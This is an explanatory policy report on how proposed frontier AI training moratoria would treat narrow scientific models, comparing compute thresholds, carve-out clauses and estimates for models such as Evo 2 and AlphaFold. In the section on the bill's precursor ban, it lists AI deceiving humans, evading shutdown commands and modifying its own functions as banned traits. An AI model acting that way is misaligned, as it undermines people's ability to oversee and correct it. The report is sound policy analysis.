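# Exemptions for narrow and scientific AI under a moratorium on frontier AI training

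## What does a training moratorium stop, and what is narrow AI?

A moratorium on frontier AI training is a legal halt, national or international, on training new general-purpose AI models above a set scale. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude, for example, write software, summarise contracts and answer questions about chemistry. People who propose a moratorium want to stop such models from growing more capable before anyone knows how to control them. They usually say they do not object to specialised systems that forecast the weather or read X-rays. These systems are commonly called narrow AI, which means AI that performs one task or a small family of related tasks. A carve-out is a provision that lets work on narrow AI continue under a moratorium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation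 of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, contains a draft treaty with such a provision. The treaty would ban the largest training runs but still allow "safe and beneficial narrow AI models".

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in the US Congress to pause the training of advanced AI and ban superintelligence (roughly, AI that surpasses people in most fields), according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed a law to slow frontier development but rejected a full pause, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

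### What a training run makes

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called weights or parameters, each of which sets how strongly one node in a network influences another. During a training run, computers feed the model examples, compare its output with the desired answer, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. The result is a file of weights that the developer can copy, sell or run.

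The data are the examples, the code is the instructions people write to set up the network and train it, and the weights are what the training run produces. Two laboratories could start from much the same code, train one model on protein sequences and the other on web text, and end up with models that have almost no uses in common.

A moratorium on training applies to the step that produces a model's weights, so it does not by itself recall existing models. Scher and colleagues would leave current models in use, and their inspectors would first check whether a group of chips was running an old model or training a new one. Their draft also restricts research into better algorithms. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, so a limit on scale alone would become less effective over time.

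Developers usually train a model in stages. The first, pre-training, gives the model its broad base. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and uses billions or trillions of examples. Fine-tuning continues training from the finished weights on a smaller, chosen set of data. The report's example is a general-purpose model trained further on radiological images.

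Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that fine-tuning takes around 1% as much computation as pre-training in most cases. They knew of one large exception, a small robotics model. Fine-tuning's share may have grown since then. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from work done after pre-training and from extra computation when models are used.

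Whether a moratorium covers fine-tuning matters for carve-outs because fine-tuning is the cheap way to turn a general model into a specialised one. According to The Standard, the House bill would forbid both training and fine-tuning covered systems during the pause. A hospital that wanted to adapt a covered model to its own scans would have to wait, however modest its purpose.

### Counting the computation

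The proposals measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

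For language models there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a unit of training data, such as a word fragment. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing language model, explains that the 6 comes from counting the operations that involve each weight when the model processes a token. On the way forward through the network, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. On the way back, the computer works out how the error depends on the weights and on the inputs to each layer, which takes about twice as many operations and adds four. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) used this estimate, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend it to companies working out their obligations under EU law.

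Training a hypothetical model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10^9 × 10^11, or 6 × 10^20, FLOP. A single A100 running at half its top speed would need a little over six weeks, and 64 of them would need about 17 hours, but the training compute is the same. If the developer later fine-tunes the model on another 1 billion tokens, that adds 6 × 10^18 FLOP, one hundredth of the compute used in the original run.

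The factor of 6 applies to dense transformers, the design behind most language models. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025), a study of networks that predict the forces between atoms, treats the compute needed for a forward pass as a constant that depends on the architecture, and its formula gives 6 only where ordinary dense layers dominate. The shortcut can therefore be inaccurate for the scientific models that a carve-out is meant to cover. The Commission also accepts a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the top speed, and the fraction of that speed achieved. It asks for accuracy within 30%.

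### Why compute stands in for capability

A moratorium is meant to limit capability, but nobody can measure the capability of a model that does not yet exist, and forecasting it is hard. Bengio and colleagues note that new capabilities "sometimes emerge unpredictably" and that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will perform in the world. Waiting to test a trained model would also defeat the aim. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to police every use of it.

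Compute avoids this problem. A developer about to spend millions of dollars on a training run knows roughly how many parameters and tokens it will involve. Heim and Koessler add that a company renting out the chips can check the total compute without seeing the data or the design.

The case for compute thresholds rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that general-purpose models make smaller prediction errors when trained with more compute. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but call compute a "very crude proxy for risk", because each of these relationships is only approximate. They would use a threshold as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and base any lasting restrictions on the findings.

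A compute threshold matters much more under a moratorium, because crossing it is itself the offence. Heim and Koessler also hold that, other things equal, stricter rules should come with higher thresholds. Scher and colleagues instead start their ban at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous and that guessing too high could be catastrophic. That is a sensible way to choose a threshold if one shares their view of the stakes, but a low threshold combined with a hard ban is also the combination most likely to catch models that nobody is worried about.

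Compute can't be used to classify those models, either, because the formula doesn't account for what the tokens are. At equal model size, a trillion tokens of web text and a trillion letters of DNA take the same compute to train on. An outsider can verify compute without looking at the data, but for the same reason compute can't be used to tell whether a model is narrow, so an exemption needs some other test.

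### Four specialised systems

Four kinds of system will serve as examples.

- A protein structure predictor, such as AlphaFold 3 from Google DeepMind, takes the sequence of amino acids that make up a protein. It returns the positions of the atoms in three dimensions, which is to say the shape into which the chain folds.
- A weather model takes the present state of the atmosphere: temperature, pressure, wind and humidity at points on a grid around the globe. It returns the same quantities for a later hour, and forecasters can feed that result back in to look further ahead.
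- A medical image classifier takes a scan, for instance a chest X-ray. It returns a score for each condition on a fixed list, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung.
- A genome model, such as Evo 2, takes a stretch of DNA written out as letters. It returns probabilities for the letter that comes next, which biologists can use to judge how unusual a mutation looks or to generate new sequences.

### Four meanings of "narrow"

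All four of these are narrow in ordinary speech, but a treaty has to state what makes them narrow, and the word has at least four meanings. A system can have a narrow purpose, meaning that its developer intends it for one job. Its training data can be narrow, all of one kind or from one field. Its outputs can be narrow, such as a list of scores rather than free text. Or its abilities can be narrow, meaning that it does few things well, whatever anyone intended. A system that is narrow in one of these senses is often narrow in the others, but not always.

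| System | Purpose | Training data | Outputs | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray classifier built from scratch | narrow | narrow | narrow | narrow |
| General language model fine-tuned to read X-rays | narrow | broad | broad | broad |
| Speech transcriber | narrow | broad (talk on any subject) | broad (any text) | narrow |
| Genome model | broad within biology | narrow (DNA only) | narrow | broad within biology |

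The two X-ray readers could do the same work, but one of them can do nothing else. The other began as a general language model, and because fine-tuning adjusts existing weights without erasing them, it may still write software if asked. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) classifies such a model as general-purpose because its makers first built it without a specific task in mind. The transcriber can print any sentence in the language, but only if someone has spoken it, so the European Commission treats a model that can only transcribe as outside its general-purpose category.

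Bengio and colleagues list both AlphaFold 3 and the genome model Evo 2 as general-purpose AI because users can adapt such models to a variety of tasks. A model that predicts protein structures, for example, also helps to predict which proteins interact and to design small ring-shaped molecules. The first edition of their report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), reserved "narrow AI" for systems that learn one specific task and have a small body of knowledge to match. So AlphaFold 3, the best-known example of harmless scientific AI, does not count as narrow in the leading international survey of the field. This classification is not evidence of danger, but a treaty that used the same definition would also classify the model as general-purpose.

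Some other definitions of narrow AI would be even stranger in a treaty. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) counts every existing system as narrow, including large language models, because none has the general intelligence of a person. An exemption for narrow AI in that sense would cover everything the moratorium is meant to stop. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects that "a single task or domain" no longer distinguishes narrow systems from general ones when the domain is language, and proposes measuring narrowness by how much human rework a system needs when circumstances change. By that measure, most large adaptable models are also narrow.

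*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) measures specialisation by the number of tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, which is closer to what a treaty could use. By this measure, a system can be very complicated inside and still be specialised, like a large firm with one product. The tasks are hard to count, as the paper partly concedes. For example, predicting the structure of any protein could count as one task, or as millions if each protein is a separate task.

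A system can be narrow in any of these senses and still be powerful or dangerous. *AI as IA* (2025) uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, as an example of narrow superintelligence. Deep Blue was far better than people at one thing. Its skill at chess was harmless, but the same degree of skill at designing viruses would not be. The phrase "safe and beneficial narrow AI" therefore requires a system to be safe and beneficial as well as narrow.

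### Two ways for a carve-out to fail

An exemption can be so tight that it bans harmless science, or so loose that it allows what the moratorium exists to stop. If a treaty exempts only models with narrow abilities, and defines "narrow" as Bengio and colleagues do, a large successor to AlphaFold 3 is not exempt, although nobody expects it to escape human control. If a treaty exempts any model with a narrow purpose, a developer can train a large general model, declare that it is for reading X-rays, and keep the model's other abilities.

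How to weigh these errors depends on how serious one believes the danger is. An overly tight rule delays medicines and forecasts, and some people will die who might have lived, but governments can notice the mistake and amend the rule. An overly loose rule could lead to a loss of control that nobody can reverse, if the proponents of a moratorium are right, so Scher and colleagues lean towards caution. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe very unlikely will reasonably give the lost research more weight and want a wide exemption. Moving the boundary reduces one error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, a treaty would need a test that tracks a model's abilities more closely than compute or declared purpose does, and that gives a result before the training run begins.

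## What do the moratorium proposals exempt?

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues exempts narrow AI in three ways. Small training runs need no permission, officials can grant exceptions for larger ones, and the clause on research does not restrict most work on specific applications. Campaigners and American legislators have used simpler methods, mainly a compute limit and a definition of the AI they want to stop.

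### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

The draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets three limits on training compute:

- The Monitored Threshold is 10^22 FLOP. Anyone may train a model below it without approval. A run above it needs approval and monitoring.
- The Strict Threshold is 10^24 FLOP. The draft prohibits training runs above it.
- The Strict Post-training Threshold is 10^23 FLOP. It caps further training of a model that already exists, including any model older than the agreement.

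Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the Monitored Threshold in about two weeks and the Strict Threshold in about four years if they ran at half their top speed. Any larger cluster of H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, whatever its owner ran on it, and the draft's examples of clusters that would be monitored include "every supercomputer". A national weather service's supercomputer could therefore be inspected even if all its training runs were small enough to need no approval.

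The post-training limit restricts work on existing scientific models more than work on new ones. A laboratory could, with approval, use almost 10^24 FLOP to train a new protein structure predictor, but only a tenth as much to improve one that predates the agreement. The lower limit makes sense for general-purpose models, since an old one may already be very capable and a little more training could improve it a lot. It is hard to see what danger the limit prevents in a weather model.

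Size matters so much in the draft because its definition of AI excludes very little. It covers any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action in the physical, social or digital world. Scher and colleagues concede that this is "possibly too broad", and that a better version would make clear that it leaves out spellcheckers and image recognition. They kept it broad because a treaty that covered only machine learning might encourage researchers to look for other routes to superintelligence. The draft would not restrict spellcheckers, because they take so little compute to train, but it could restrict a very large image recogniser.

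Under Article II, the parties must assume that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. On that wording, a good purpose is no defence, even for a group of hospitals that trained an oversized scan reader without permission. The rule means enforcers don't have to prove intent, which a serious violator would hide.

Scher and colleagues also discuss a treaty whose ban depends on purpose, the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people. They note that this wording doesn't prevent someone from making such a weapon by accident. Their own agreement has to prevent accidents too, because they believe a developer could create superintelligence without meaning to.

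For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must also use only training methods on a whitelist that the treaty's technical body maintains. The whitelist is meant to keep new algorithms from making medium-sized runs as powerful as today's largest. It could restrict science more than language modelling, because most language models are transformers, while a network for molecules or the atmosphere may have the geometry of its subject built into it. The definition of the whitelist has no exception for narrow models, so a chemist with a new design would have to wait for the technical body to add it.

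### Carve-outs for larger runs

Article IV of the draft allows carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that officials deem safe. A carve-out can permit a training run above the Strict Threshold.

MIRI has published two versions of this article. The earlier one accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The two versions have the same thresholds but different procedures.

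| | Version published with the book | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants a carve-out | The Executive Council, by a two-thirds vote, for activities that the Director-General deems safe | The technical body, subject to veto |
| What happens if inspectors do not answer a request to train between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The run counts as approved after 30 days, unless the inspectors ask for more time | The run cannot start, because inspectors must approve it in writing |
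| Which training methods are allowed | No whitelist | Only whitelisted methods above 10^22 FLOP |

A scientist who wants an exemption would probably find it easier to persuade a technical body, as the later version requires, than two-thirds of a council of states. But under the later version, a request is no longer approved by default if officials fail to answer it. Under the earlier rule, *Article IV* on the If Anyone Builds It website, the agency had to reply within 30 days to prevent default approval, but it could extend that deadline as often as it liked by giving notice. If the delay became excessive, the applicant's state could only appeal to the Director or the Executive Council.

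The earlier version also describes a milder exemption, which gives a class of training runs between the two main thresholds a presumption of approval. That would suit medical imaging, where many hospitals might train similar models of moderate size and reviewing each one separately would add little.

Both versions leave their central terms undefined. The carve-outs exempt activities, such as "medical technology", without specifying what properties a model must have. A classifier that scores chest X-rays is medical technology, but so, arguably, is a large general-purpose model sold to hospitals. Weather forecasting and basic biology are not on the list, though either could be exempted as "other activities". The only test of safety in Article IV is an official's judgement.

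Access to an exemption can also depend on whether a country has joined the treaty. Scher and colleagues model the preamble of their draft on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which offers the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology to states that join. Article I of the draft similarly allows only member states to do AI work that needs international supervision. A medical researcher in a country that had not joined could not apply for an exemption, however harmless the model.

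### Research on applications

An exemption for training would be of little use if scientists could not legally develop the methods. Article VIII restricts research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. It leaves application-specific research unrestricted if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Scher and colleagues hope the restriction will do negligible harm outside AI, but accept that it must be "somewhat broad" within the field. The draft also bars some research on chip design, no matter how specialised the software involved.

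Article VIII is difficult to apply because researchers often do not know in advance how widely a method will be useful. For example, Google researchers presented the transformer in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate between languages. A committee applying Article VIII that year might well have allowed the research, since translation is a fairly specific application. Scher and colleagues themselves cite an estimate that the transformer cut the number of operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2.

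The research restriction is meant to prevent large jumps in efficiency, which worry Scher and colleagues because they could arrive with little warning. Missing a rare advance like the transformer is therefore a more serious problem here than it would usually be, though most application research produces nothing like it and a rule can work without catching every case. A strict reading of the clause would catch more of these jumps, but it would also cover a good deal of ordinary work on how to train scientific models efficiently.

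### PauseAI and "general" systems

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes a global treaty that would allow the training of "general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" only if developers can guarantee that the systems are safe. PauseAI says the rule "does not target narrow AI systems", such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

The proposal exempts science only through the word "general", which it does not define. It defines a model as "more powerful than GPT-4" if the model has more than 10^12 parameters, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or if its developers expect its capabilities to exceed those of GPT-4. A protein structure predictor of modest size already exceeds GPT-4 at predicting protein structures, so the capability test makes sense only for general systems. The proposal's opening summary omits "general" and would pause the training of all "AI systems more powerful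 than GPT-4".

Other parts of the same proposal would cover narrow systems. PauseAI wants an international agency to approve new training runs for models above a certain size, such as 1 billion parameters. It also proposes banning the use of copyrighted material in training, which could affect a scientific model trained on journal articles. Neither rule has an exception for narrow models, and every model would have to be free of dangerous capabilities before release. The missing exceptions may be oversights in a document that campaigners wrote for the public, but a government turning it into law would have to decide whether each rule should cover narrow systems.

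### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The American bill is closer to becoming law but still far from it, since neither chamber's version has left committee. Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 the next day. According to The Standard, the Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

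The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both houses on 3 November, the Hong Kong outlet HK01 reported in *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. Pending bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. They would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

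The bill has a temporary part and a permanent part, and they treat narrow AI very differently.

The temporary part is a pause on advanced AI. The Standard reports that the House bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. That is ten times MIRI's Strict Threshold. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Companies would then need the government's authorisation to develop advanced models and its approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

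Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He is right that the pause would not cover most medical models, but only because they are small. The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists no exemption for science or medicine, and the reported definition of an advanced system depends only on compute. The new department's secretary would adjust the threshold each year. If AI developers found ways to do more with less compute, the secretary would have good reason to lower it, and a scientific model exempt one year might not be exempt the next.

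The permanent part bans superintelligence, which the sponsors redefined during September. In their early summary, Sanders and Casar included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. When they introduced the bill, their press release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defined superintelligence as a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. The later definition is better for narrow AI because a system such as a protein structure predictor surpasses people in one domain, which can't plausibly count as "most domains".

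The bill's second definition of superintelligence does not depend on breadth. As the Los Angeles Times describes it, this definition covers any AI with sufficient capabilities "to plan and execute" the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence similarly. The word "plan" is important for biologists because a genome model might propose a dangerous sequence, but it does not plan or carry out an attack.

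### The ban on precursor characteristics

Another provision of the bill could still apply to that genome model. It would ban AI systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify a system's own functions. HK01 adds evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds better versions of itself. HK01 says the ban would cover any system with such characteristics, so the compute threshold apparently does not apply.

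These characteristics are reasonable warning signs in a general-purpose model. A chatbot that can help design a pathogen probably has broad scientific ability, and one that deceives its developers may be hard to control. In a narrow system, the same characteristics may not indicate progress toward superintelligence. A poker program deceives humans when it bluffs. A genome model that helps design a virus may be dangerous, but it is no closer to general intelligence than a weather model is.

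Whether specialised biology models stay legal depends largely on whether the bill bans a capacity or a use. Common Dreams reports that Casar pointed to a prohibition on using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons. Such a rule would let vaccine researchers use a genome model but punish someone who used the same model to make a weapon. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with the capacity to help make such weapons. In the sponsors' press release, as reprinted in the Orlando Advocate, Casar also speaks of halting "the capacity to develop biochemical weapons". If the bill bans the capacity, a small, specialised biology model could be permanently illegal while a much larger model without such knowledge faced only a temporary pause.

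Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, general AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. The press release supports this, since it lists hacking past restrictions, creating "never-before-seen viruses" and automating AI research as things that AI models have recently shown they can do. All three resemble items on the list of precursors. Creating new viruses is also something one would expect from a specialised genome model, so the objection applies to scientific tools as well as chatbots.

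The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, would have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to repair a system instead of destroying it. According to The Standard, the prison terms are for people who breach the rules recklessly, which should protect a biologist who had no reason to suspect that a model could help with weapons. Neither provision settles what happens when the useful capability is also the dangerous one. For example, removing a model's ability to predict which mutations help a virus infect cells may also remove the reason for having the model.

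Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports. Casar responds to people who prefer voluntary commitments that no other industry sets its own limits according to its tolerance for risk. That is a fair argument for binding rules, but it leaves open which scientific models the rules should cover.

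### How the same system fares under different proposals

Five hypothetical cases show how far the proposals diverge. The column for the American bill assumes that its pause is in force and that the press accounts of its precursor clause are accurate.

| Case | MIRI draft | PauseAI | American bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| New X-ray classifier, 10^19 FLOP | No approval needed | Exempt as narrow | Outside the pause |
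| New protein structure predictor, 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Needs approval and whitelisted methods | Exempt as narrow, but may need approval for its size | Outside the pause |
| New weather model, 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Banned without a carve-out | Exempt as narrow, but may need approval for its size | Paused |
| Existing general model of over 10^25 FLOP, fine-tuned on X-rays with 10^20 FLOP | No approval needed | Not addressed | Forbidden |
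| New genome model, 10^21 FLOP, that could help to design a weapon | No approval needed | Release barred | Banned |

The MIRI draft and the American bill treat the last two rows in opposite ways, reflecting what their drafters fear. Scher and colleagues mainly want to prevent a general system from escaping human control. They don't expect a small genome model to do that, and brief fine-tuning adds little to a model already in use. Sanders and Casar also want to stop AI from helping with weapons, and to keep the most advanced systems as they are until a regulator exists. A treaty that pursued both aims would have to exempt models from each restriction separately, because a model can pose one danger without the other.

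### Four kinds of exemption

Depending on the proposal, a model can be exempt because of its size, because it falls outside the definition of what is banned, because it appears on a list, or because an official exempts it.

**Size** is the easiest of these to apply before training starts. Under the MIRI draft, a developer who stays below 10^22 FLOP does not have to show that a model is narrow. However, a size limit makes no exception for large scientific models that are specialised, and it exempts small models that are dangerous for reasons unrelated to scale. It also leaves open how fast the limit should fall as algorithms improve, and whether improvements in language models should lower the limit for weather models.

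**A definition of what is banned** exempts everything else without naming it. The clearest example is a statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, which Scher and colleagues cite. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Such a ban need not affect the AI used by a hospital or a weather service. But a definition based on abilities is hard to apply before training, when there is no model to test. PauseAI's "general" and Article VIII's "general cognitive capabilities" have this problem, and neither text specifies a test or how much generality is too much.

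**A named list** of exempt models would give scientists more certainty, but none of these proposals contains a closed list. The MIRI draft gives self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples of what officials might approve, so developers in those fields would still have to ask. Arms control has used lists before. The Washington Naval Treaty named the ships that each country had to scrap, according to a note in the If Anyone Builds It version. Lists work well for ships because they already exist and inspectors can count them. A list that named AlphaFold 3 would not cover its successor, and if it named "protein structure prediction" instead, someone would have to decide whether a model that also designs proteins still belongs.

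Under the MIRI draft, whether a large scientific model may be trained therefore depends mostly on official discretion, and the American bill would give its new department a similar role once the pause ended. There is a good case for discretion, because officials can examine a particular run, including its code and data, and can correct a mistake without renegotiating a treaty. If nobody can yet define narrow AI reliably, appointing someone to judge may be better than writing a poor definition into law.

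But discretion also exposes science to politics. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China are the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, and a researcher elsewhere may reasonably worry that a carve-out will depend on relations between those two governments. Officials would also have more reason to refuse requests than to approve them, because they would be blamed for approving a dangerous model, while few people would hear of a drug that went undiscovered because a request sat unanswered. Scher and colleagues might welcome some of that caution, since they accept that their agreement gives up beneficial AI capabilities. But even a cautious official would need a standard for telling safe models from unsafe ones, and the carve-out clause does not provide one.

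## Would scientific AI models exceed the compute limits?

Most scientific AI models would not exceed the limits. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, surveyed 1,196 biology models released since September 2024. Among those whose developers reported enough to estimate training compute, the estimates ranged from 10^17 FLOP, a few minutes' work for one H100 chip, to 10^24 FLOP. Even the largest of these training runs were about a hundred times smaller than those of frontier AI. But a few protein and genome models used close to 10^24 FLOP, where the MIRI draft's ban begins, and at least one used more. Whether anyone may train successors to those few models would depend on the carve-out clause.

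### The compute behind Evo 2

The clearest case is Evo 2, the genome model from the Arc Institute, a US research non-profit. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, report that the larger version has 40 billion parameters and that they trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. The rule of thumb gives:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

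*Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) gives almost the same figure for Evo 2 and puts Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized language model, at 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Evo 2 was trained on 2,000 H100 chips, according to Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*. At half their top speed, those chips would need about 26 days to train it.

Evo 2 therefore used more than twice the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold, but less than a quarter of the 10^25 operations at which the American bill's pause would apply.

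The formula counts only the operations that involve the model's weights. It omits the work of relating distant letters to one another, which matters more for longer stretches of DNA, and Evo 2 can process a million letters at once. The formula also assumes a transformer, while Evo 2 combines the transformer's attention mechanism with other components. Brixi and colleagues say this design runs up to 1.3 times as fast as a well-optimised transformer on stretches of 16,000 letters and three times as fast on a million. The formula would give the same figure for a transformer of the same size trained on the same data, although that transformer would take longer to train.

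The 2.2 × 10^24 figure also excludes trial runs, including the Arc team's tests of various data mixtures. The MIRI draft's definition of a training run includes large-scale searches for good settings if they update a model's parameters, but it does not specify whether the compute used in these searches counts towards the final model.

None of this is likely to bring Evo 2 back under 10^24 FLOP, but small errors matter for models nearer a threshold. The smaller Evo 2 is nominally a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which takes just over 10^23 FLOP. *C3P* (2026), a paper on a model of bacterial gene regulation, points out that it has 6.5 billion parameters, which lowers the figure to 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the 10^23 threshold.

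Estimating compute from the number of chips can be even less accurate. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimates that xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese protein model with 100 billion parameters, took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Its developers used 768 A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023. An inspector who knew only the chips and the dates, and assumed that the chips ran at half speed throughout, would calculate 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate, and it would put the model above the Strict Threshold instead of below it. The chips may have been idle or doing other work for part of that time, so an inspector would need logs of how they were used.

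### Where specialised models fall

Evo 2's predecessor, Evo 1, was far smaller. It had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion letters of DNA, according to *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation*. Asimov Press says Evo 2 took about 150 times as much compute as AlphaFold and about twice as much as ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. It doesn't specify which version of AlphaFold. The table converts those ratios into rough figures.

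| Model | Subject | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Highest line passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 15 billion parameters | Protein sequences | 10^22 or more | Epoch AI | 10^22 |
| Evo 1 | Bacterial and viral DNA | 1.3 × 10^22 | Rule of thumb | 10^22 |
| AlphaFold | Protein structures | About 1.5 × 10^22 | Ratio from Asimov Press | 10^22 |
| Evo 2, smaller version | DNA of all kinds of life | 9.4 × 10^22 | Rule of thumb | 10^22 |
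| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Protein sequences | 6 × 10^23 | Epoch AI | 10^23 |
| ESM3 | Proteins | About 1.1 × 10^24 | Ratio from Asimov Press | 10^23, perhaps 10^24 |
| Evo 2, larger version | DNA of all kinds of life | 2.2 × 10^24 | Rule of thumb | 10^24 |

A ratio of "about twice" is too imprecise to show whether ESM3 is above or below 10^24. None of the models comes near 10^25, let alone 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that general-purpose AI first passed 10^26 in February 2025, with xAI's Grok-3.

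Scientific models that predict a specific property, such as a protein's structure, tend to be smaller than those that learn to continue a sequence, as language models do. Epoch AI finds that the top sequence-continuing models use about ten times as much compute as the top property-predicting ones. So a new training run for AlphaFold, the usual example of what a moratorium should spare, would need approval and monitoring under the MIRI draft, but not an exemption from its compute limits. The models that would need an exemption are built and trained much like language models.

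Raising the Strict Threshold to 10^25 FLOP would spare them all, but it would also allow general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Evo 2 is just below both. A threshold between Evo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 would depend on a difference of about a third, which is no larger than the errors in the estimates.

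### Weather, medical and driving models

Outside biology, a weather forecasting model trained on 32 H100s for four weeks at half their top speed would use about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. That is enough to need approval under the MIRI draft but only a twenty-fifth of the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Reaching the Strict Threshold would take about 1,000 H100s running at the same speed for a little over three weeks. A hospital training an X-ray classifier on a handful of chips would struggle to reach that threshold. A company building self-driving cars might have enough chips, but it could apply for a carve-out.

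Weather models could reach the limit by becoming more detailed. Halving the distance between points on the map quadruples their number, which also quadruples the compute if the work per point stays the same. Three halvings would multiply the hypothetical run's compute by 64, to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The draft's counting rule could make this worse. It counts either the operations actually performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. This prevents language-model developers from lowering their count by switching to less precise 8-bit arithmetic, which is presumably the rule's purpose. But on the natural reading, a 32-bit operation counts as two, so a scientific model that needs the extra precision would reach the limit after half as many operations.

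### Continuing to train an older model

The MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of older models is generous for small models. Biologists used one such model, Evo 1.5, to design new working genes. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes how its developers extended Evo 1's training from 315 billion to 470 billion tokens. The extra 155 billion tokens took about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below even the Monitored Threshold, so the team would not have had to ask for permission.

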